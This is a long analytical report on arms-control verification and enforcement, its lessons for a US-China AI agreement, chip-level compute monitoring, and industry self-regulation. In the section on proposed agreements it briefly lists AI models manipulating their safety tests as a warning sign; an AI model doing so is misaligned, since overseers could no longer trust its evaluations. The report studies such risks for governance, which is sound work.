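The clearest test of the theory is a pair of negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but intermediate-range missiles were small, and their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because inspectors would also learn about weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might see stealth and radar technology.

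In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production site. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so American engineers designed a sensor for the factory exit that could distinguish the two without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, knowing that the inspections would miss some violations.

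Politics changed between the rounds, as well as the inspection plan. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that the large cuts of the 1980s and later coincided with improving relations, and that both countries had decided they could manage with fewer weapons. An earlier Soviet leader might have rejected the sensor too. But the negotiators were still arguing about inspections after they had settled the limits, which is hard to explain if friendlier relations were all that mattered.

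### What happened after a breach

An arms agreement can fail because nobody detects a breach, nobody punishes it, or the limit never restrained anyone. The treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons failed in different ways.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a secret Soviet biological weapons program that ran from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Members of the convention filed yearly reports on their laboratories from 1987, but it took a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 to expose the program.

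Britain and the United States responded to Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by pressing Soviet leaders in private instead of imposing sanctions. It is hard to say whether the treaty restrained any other country. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so its membership may reflect a decision it had already made.

In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its ambassador argued that a country could still hide weapons work at undeclared sites, and American officials also worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets. If they were right, the plan met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, that inspections detect cheating and that they not reveal too much else.

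The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and a member can demand a short-notice inspection that the accused state may not refuse. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American military action and gave up the stockpile it declared, but its government kept using chemical weapons. Investigators detected the attacks, so the main failure was in the response. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the treaty's members waited until April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, which is a borderline case of coercion. Even force did not stop the attacks at first. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 after a sarin attack, and Syria used chemical weapons again the next year.

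The Chemical Weapons Convention did more to restrain the countries with the largest stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under international inspection. But the United States has since accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. According to Wasil and colleagues, the convention's inspectors had not formally investigated the accusation by 2024 because the evidence was "insufficiently substantiated".

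Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have several reasons to comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear sites, they receive help with nuclear power, and the United States has promised to protect many of them. The IAEA cannot punish violators, but it can refer them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Iran shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear program in 2002, IAEA inspectors then found violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. A country has little reason to keep a promise if sanctions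 return even when it keeps it. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two countries were in conflict again in 2026.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many of the members without nuclear weapons would probably never have built them anyway, but some were tempted. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up a secret program by putting their alliance in doubt. A security guarantee makes a bomb less necessary and gives the protector something to withdraw. Because inspections, aid, guarantees and possible sanctions were combined, the record cannot show how well any one of them would work alone.

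### How the American and Russian limits ended

No outside body could enforce the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, placed on each other. Each side relied on its own monitoring and on the threat to resume building.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977, though both sides said they would keep to it |
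| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All land-based intermediate-range missiles | Satellites and inspections | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian violation |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites, data exchange and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
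| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange and inspections | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

New START, the last of these treaties, shows how an agreement can weaken in stages. Liang and Kimball (2026) report in *New START on the Brink* that both countries met its limits by the 2018 deadline. It was the first treaty to let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia never let them resume. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, but Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits.

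The United States responded by suspending its own part in the checks, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. Satellites could still count launchers fairly well, but not the warheads inside the missiles. In January 2025 the State Department concluded that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but it was highly confident that there had been no large-scale breach.

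Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States never replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* quotes an American official who knew of no informal understanding to keep the limits.

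Since then, no binding treaty has limited either arsenal. The remaining agreements, such as the 1963 hotline and an agreement to announce missile launches, are mostly meant to prevent an accidental war. Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders declared in November that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. Putin added that nobody would be forced to comply.

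### How much was reciprocity?

These treaties are the main evidence that reciprocity can maintain lasting limits between equals, and some episodes support that claim. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, a further arms cut that had not yet taken effect. In 2023 each side blocked the other's checks but kept to the agreed limits on weapons. Both times, the response roughly matched the breach or withdrawal.

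The end of the INF Treaty fits the theory less well. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years while Russia kept the missile. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that this is typical because American officials want to protect the negotiating process, so they avoid acting on violations and keep complying long after opponents have stopped. If so, the threat of retaliation was weaker than the theory assumes. The delay may have been tolerable because a few extra missiles did not change the nuclear balance much.

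The limits may also have required little of the governments that agreed to them. Russia has about 4,300 warheads, down from more than 40,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. But much of that fall followed the end of the Cold War, and treaties may have recorded cuts that both governments wanted anyway. In Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said Russia would not worry too much whether the United States had 1,550 warheads or 3,550. A country with that attitude has little reason to cheat. The superpowers also used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, according to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020).

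The INF Treaty is the best case of reciprocity supporting a deep limit. It led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy almost 2,700 missiles, and no third party could have forced them to. The treaty then survived for almost three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. Downs and colleagues would object that the Soviet Union was already collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway, but that does not explain why the treaty lasted so long afterward.

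Reciprocity explains much less about the other treaties. No government is known to have responded to the Soviet or Syrian breach by rebuilding its own biological or chemical weapons. So the claim seems right only in a limited form. Lasting limits between equals have not depended on an outside enforcer. Reciprocity helped sustain them while each side wanted the other's restraint, but not once one side had a stronger reason to leave. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build defenses against smaller states, and it let New START expire while calling for a treaty that included China. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail the same way if a third country began to catch up.

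### Which lessons carry over to AI

The first lesson Wasil and colleagues draw from these treaties for AI is that verification is essential. The biological treaty supports this, since a huge program stayed hidden for 16 years. But the battleship treaties and SALT I worked without inspectors, and Syria cheated despite inspections. The cases therefore support the narrower lesson that the parties need some reliable way to detect a serious breach, and that detection is not enough when powerful allies protect the violator.

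They also warn that relying on the Security Council can lead to deadlock, which may be the best-supported lesson. The United States and China can both veto the council's actions, so it could punish smaller states for breaking an AI agreement but not either of them. The two most important parties would have to hold each other to the deal.

The case for sharing benefits is weaker. Help with civilian technology may have attracted members to the NPT, but similar help with chemistry did not stop Syria from violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sharing technology can also spread the capability that the agreement is meant to control. India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Sharing advanced AI could be even riskier, because the same model might serve both civilian and military purposes.

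*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that where verification seems impossible, some researchers turn instead to shared norms, confidence-building measures and networks of experts. These may prevent misunderstandings between governments that intend to comply. But the Soviet biological program was still running after the first four years of annual reports, which suggests that such measures can't be relied on to expose a government that doesn't intend to comply.

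The evidence also comes from a narrow range of cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two major ones on other weapons. Several of the nuclear agreements were between the same two rivals, so they are not independent tests of whether rivals can cooperate.

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI is a mixed case. A large data center resembles a battleship, since it takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. The work inside is more like the interwar aircraft industry, because the same chips can serve a hospital, an army or a banned training run. The chips may also hold model weights and military secrets that neither government would show the other. China's more closed political system adds to the problem, since its rivals can learn less from public sources and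 its government may have more to lose from inspections. An inspection deal would probably need a device like the missile sensor that confirms one fact about a training run and reveals almost nothing else.

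## What monitoring of AI could detect, and what proposed agreements would do next

The American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant knew where the plant was, but inspectors under an AI agreement would also have to look for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking how known chips are used. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because progress in AI keeps reducing the number of chips a violator would need.

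### What outsiders can see

Large data centers are fairly easy to find. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that scanned such images found every data center above that size. It missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four.

Satellites would be far more useful for monitoring a high limit on training compute than a low one. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them need about three days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes about a month, and the building that houses them may look like any other from above. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10,000 chips about eight years, so a violator would need a much larger site. Of the four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's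 comparison that set a limit, two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24.

The number of chips needed also falls over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in three years would take about 370.

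New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. For example, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to a monitored data center. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could test such methods now by using them to detect breaches of export controls.

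Some AI work is hard to detect from outside the building where it happens. Research on better algorithms may need few chips, so MIRI's proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check compliance with its limits on research. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which reduces the task but still leaves it difficult. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

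A company's internal use of a finished model is also hard to monitor, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the model's weights so they cannot leave one data center, then watching that center closely.

### Six layers of verification

Scher and Thiergart organize their survey around three things a government might want to know: where the chips are, whether a known data center is carrying out a large training run, and whether a test result came from the model in question. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort the available methods into six layers. The table follows their descriptions, but the last column is partly inferred from how each method works.

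| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Some features are common, but making them secure against governments needs much more research | Low if the record stays confidential, high if someone breaks the chip's security |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the operator's declaration | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but security problems remain | The devices handle sensitive data, so both sides must vet them |
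| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but technical problems remain | Low for the sensor, higher if inspectors also repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations of any kind | Could start soonest | Limited if staff report only violations |
| Interviews with staff | Violations of any kind | Could start soonest | Inspectors may learn unrelated secrets |
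| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | Already in use | Potentially high, and the target has no say |

A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement, and several together would catch violations that one missed. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it is 87.5%. But the layers may not be independent, because a government that can stop its staff from talking to inspectors can probably also stop them from becoming whistleblowers.

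Whistleblower programs and interviews also depend on a violation involving many people. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal to build AI agents that obey treaties, argues that ordinary AI agents would be less likely than human staff to report a breach. Both methods may therefore become less useful as AI does more of the work.

Both surveys describe a way to rule out a large training run at a known site. The operator records what each chip did, and inspectors check the records, for example by repeating a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the chip-hours they could not verify. A center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 are enough for a run of about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of a 10^24 FLOP limit. After ten months, the unverified hours add up to enough for a violation, so small gaps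 matter more the longer an agreement lasts.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the 128 chips in a group exchange data quickly with one another but can send out only enough to answer users' questions, too little to take part efficiently in a larger training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and would reveal little, because inspectors wouldn't need access to the operator's code.

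Most of the other methods in their survey needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise finds that the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as compute meters built into chips, are still in development. Until those mechanisms are ready, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. These inspections could start at once, but governments have often refused this kind of access in arms control.

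### Laboratory tests from 2026

Researchers have begun to test whether a chip's electrical signals reveal what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor on the power supply to record the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The monitoring software learned only from permitted activity and flagged anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

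The sensor measures only electric current, so it reveals little else. But inspectors must first record permitted work running on the operator's own chips, and if that recording is corrupted, the monitor can miss training without giving any warning.

False alarms could also be a problem in a large data center. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, and at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once. The test used only one chip and a small model, so it can't show how well that would work.

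Kimpson also cites two studies from 2026 whose monitors learned from examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's was 97% accurate on unfamiliar families of models, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, and detection fell below half in the worst cases. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, an extra check restored detection to at least 98%.

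Another approach is to monitor a whole data center instead of each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that all data entering or leaving would pass through. The gateway would give inspectors a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the content but changes if the content is altered. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

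The gateway is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is also meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data center, but it would not directly prevent the work.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A more ambitious plan would build monitoring into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could confirm that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign these confirmations.

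Rival governments would need to trust the device, so engineers would publish the design and inspectors would oversee production. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, suggests thoroughly testing one device in a thousand, chosen at random. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

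The same hardware could support two different kinds of agreement. Under a verification-only agreement, the chips would report how they were used, and other states would decide how to respond. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would block prohibited work, such as training a model above a compute limit unless it passes certain safety checks. Changing the rules would require approval from all or most participating states. A state could not leave immediately, because its existing chips would keep enforcing the agreed rules. It would first have to make new chips without this hardware, which would give the others time to react.

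A chip designed to block prohibited work makes a breach harder without punishing anyone, much as separate ballast tanks did on oil tankers. But if other states controlled an off-switch, they could shut down a violator's chips as a sanction.

The main difficulty with a ruleset is writing the rules, because a chip can count operations, but whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what someone does with the result. Aarne and Petrie also worry that a state could secretly find a flaw in the system and, if it had a veto over rule changes, might block the repair so that it could keep evading limits that still bound everyone else.

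Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

### What the proposals would do after a breach

Even with better monitoring, the other parties would still have to decide what to do when they find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this question, and the proposals that do give very different answers.

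MIRI's proposal is the strictest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for training above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This would be a deep agreement, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, had already exceeded the 10^24 limit. The coalition would deny chips to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take other action to disrupt the project.

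Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that allows development to continue unless auditors find too much risk. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold and audit models above it during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. The recommendations include no penalty for a state that refuses. To attract members, Scholefield and colleagues favor sharing the benefits of AI and using access to trade as an incentive. Under one plan they describe, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

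In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on experience with financial crime, including chairing a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own, models manipulating their safety tests, or unusual growth in chip use. If those signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified work. They would not need to trust each other if cheating was easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the better strategy.

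*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI agents that states use. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless they required it to break a particular treaty. If the treaty protected certain computer networks, for example, the agent would refuse an order to attack them.

| Proposal | What states promise | How others find a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
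| MIRI's agreement | To limit training and some research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | To allow audits above a threshold and pause models that are too risky | Audits, inspections, and customs and financial data | Each state must pause its own developers, with no stated penalty if it refuses |
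| Verification-only chips (Aarne and Petrie) | To follow agreed norms and prove it | Reports from the chips | Others retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply |
| Ruleset chips (Aarne and Petrie) | To use chips that block prohibited work | Inspections for tampering and for chips without the device | The chips block the work; states could add penalties |
| Warning-sign pact (Wagman) | To slow or pause when agreed signs appear | Monitoring that makes cheating hard to hide | Costs high enough to make cheating a bad strategy |
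| *Treaty-Following AI* | To use agents that refuse to break a treaty | Checks on the agents, with less intrusive inspections | The agents refuse; reputation and reciprocity still apply |

### Is detection useless without consequences?

The enforcement school would object that finding a breach achieves nothing unless someone responds. This is true in the repeated game, but the response does not have to be a sanction.

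Take the deep agreement from the earlier examples (T = 9, R = 3, P = 1), with an effective discount factor δ of 0.855. Suppose the other party discovers a breach after one round with probability q, and otherwise never does. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1 − q)T]/(1 − δ).

If the other party responds only by ceasing to comply, the probability of detecting a violation, q, has to be at least 88%. If a sanction also cuts the cheater's payoff in later rounds from 1 to −3, 58% is enough. If each independent layer of verification catches half of all violations, the agreement would need four layers without the sanction and two with it. Better monitoring can therefore replace some coercion, as long as the other side is willing to stop complying.

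The verification-only chip agreement is stronger than it looks, at least for declared chips, because a sensor that detects training within seconds leaves plenty of time to respond to a run that takes months. The chance of discovery may be much lower for hidden chips.

The conditional treaty has a weaker answer to the objection. If its audits showed that a developer had built something dangerous, the developer's government could use its own laws to stop the developer. But that government might want the model and ignore the auditors, and the treaty does not specify how the other governments should respond.

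Wagman accepts the objection and insists that cheating have serious consequences for the cheater. It may be harder to agree that a warning sign has appeared. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a jump in chip use, but they can't easily tell how much of a company's research is done by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman thinks this could help within a company but would not show rival governments that the other side was complying.

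Ruleset chips and treaty-following agents prevent breaches, which reduces the need for a response. But a government would have to show that it had no other chips and used no other agents. The agents also have to be reliable. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably, with a few years of work, make current AI refuse to violate international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

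### Can nuclear powers coerce each other?

The United States and China could plausibly coerce most other countries, because together they have great influence over trade and the supply of chips. An attack by either on the other's data centers is much less plausible, since it could start a nuclear war. Under MIRI's proposal, export controls would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement. The proposal also acknowledges that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to weigh its danger against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The agreement would therefore depend largely on reciprocity between the United States and China, despite its provisions for sanctions and disruption.

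Economic pressure is a more believable threat than military force. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. This threat would be used to reach an agreement rather than to punish violations. A similar threat might later deter cheating, but it would weaken as China replaced foreign suppliers with its own.

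Reciprocity avoids much of this problem because a state that resumes development would often prefer to do so anyway. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, each government mainly needs evidence that the other is complying, which a verification-only agreement would provide.

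But as in Gan's model, the threat to resume development is less believable if a race would probably end in catastrophe. The problem is worst when only one government shares MIRI's view of the danger, because the other could cheat without expecting much of a response. Chips that block prohibited work would help most in that case, since they would restrain the less worried government without any threat, but that government would first have to agree to install them.

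## What self-regulation in other industries shows

Treaties and chip controls need governments, but companies can agree among themselves to work more safely. Other industries have done this for decades, usually after an accident that frightened the public. In many of these programs, some similar companies haven't joined, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

### A chemical industry program without sanctions

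In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

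Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could satisfy one requirement, to keep reducing waste, by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it never did in the first decade.

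King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked without sanctions. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The program included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry. A facility that emitted more than this got a worse score, and each firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

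Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record in other years, but that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among firms outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, the program did some good in a way its designers did not intend.

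### Why poor performers may join

A voluntary program can suffer from adverse selection, which means it attracts the least desirable members. A company with a bad record gains more from a respectable label than a company with a good record. If the program can't exclude such a company, the company can use the label as cover, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell good members from bad. This is the reverse of the selection effect in the IMF case, where mostly willing countries signed.

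King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same part of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

The evidence that these firms joined to avoid scrutiny is weaker than it appears. Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association founded in 1872, which many firms had presumably joined for other reasons. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Some members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

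Programs with outside checks seem to attract better-performing companies. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and companies can have an independent auditor certify that they meet it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted those with better environmental records, and that these factories then improved further. Certification is more valuable to good performers because the audit makes it harder for poor performers to obtain.

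By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, an industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox's research helped bring about the reforms, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which cites a government report.

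### Outside checks and regulators in the background

Reviews of many programs support the same general conclusion. In 2008, Darnall and Sides combined earlier studies of voluntary environmental programs and found no evidence that participants improved more than other firms. Programs in which companies monitored themselves did worst. A larger review by Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, covered 103 studies of 23 programs and found that whether a program improved its members' environmental performance depended on how rigorous its internal rules were.

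Even the better programs may not achieve much. A review of case studies in the magazine *Resources* (2007) puts their effects between zero and 28%, and between zero and 10% for energy programs. In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash also find that measurable effects are usually small, and that the most effective programs are backed by community pressure and the threat of regulation.

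Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

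These two findings are compatible because a regulator can inspect a whole industry often without threatening any particular company into making a promise. A company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. Inspections also reassure a careful company that its competitors are not saving money by cutting corners.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. Self-regulation therefore had the least effect on the companies that most needed to change, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

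Two failures show what can happen when regulators leave an industry to regulate itself. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Federal environmental regulators held off on regulating the storage of toxic coal ash while electric utilities followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

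### How nuclear operators police one another

Nuclear power provides the strongest case for peer pressure. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

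The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, about 20 inspectors visited each plant for two weeks every two years. They watched how people worked and tested operators in simulators. A third of the inspectors were permanent INPO staff, a third were on long loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection.

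INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. About 40% of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner afterward. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

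The grades are not public. INPO argues in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that staff will speak frankly only if they know that outsiders cannot misuse what they say. INPO's main source of pressure is therefore closer to reputation among colleagues than to public transparency.

Nuclear plants' performance improved greatly. A typical plant in the 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output, according to a 2011 presentation published by the think tank CSIS. By the end of 2024, the median plant was capable of producing more than 93%, though this is a slightly different measure because it counts what a plant could produce rather than what it did. The plants also had fewer emergency shutdowns, and workers received less radiation.

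It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and government regulation also changed after the accident. INPO's program may also have demanded less of utilities than it seems. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that prevents such shutdowns is safer and also earns more. Some of INPO's demands may therefore have been fairly shallow, in the sense used for treaties, though utilities had not met them on their own before 1979.

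### Does INPO work without coercion?

INPO combines gentle pressure with harsher kinds. The table sorts them by the definitions used for treaties.

| What can happen to a poorly run plant | Who does it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Its chief executive has to explain a bad grade to the others | INPO and the other utilities | Non-coercive |
| Experts from better plants come to help | INPO and the other utilities | Non-coercive |
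| It pays more for insurance | The utilities' shared insurer | Border case |
| It loses its INPO membership, which could also cost it its insurance | INPO, then the insurer | Border case |
| It has to shut down | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Coercive |

The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, belongs to the utilities. It sees INPO's evaluations and charges well-rated plants less. A utility could leave INPO only if it showed the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the oil-spill commission reports that none had tried. Charging more for a risky plant protects the insurer, much as avoiding a listed country protects a bank, but the higher premium looks more like a fine because the companies that write the grades also own the insurer.

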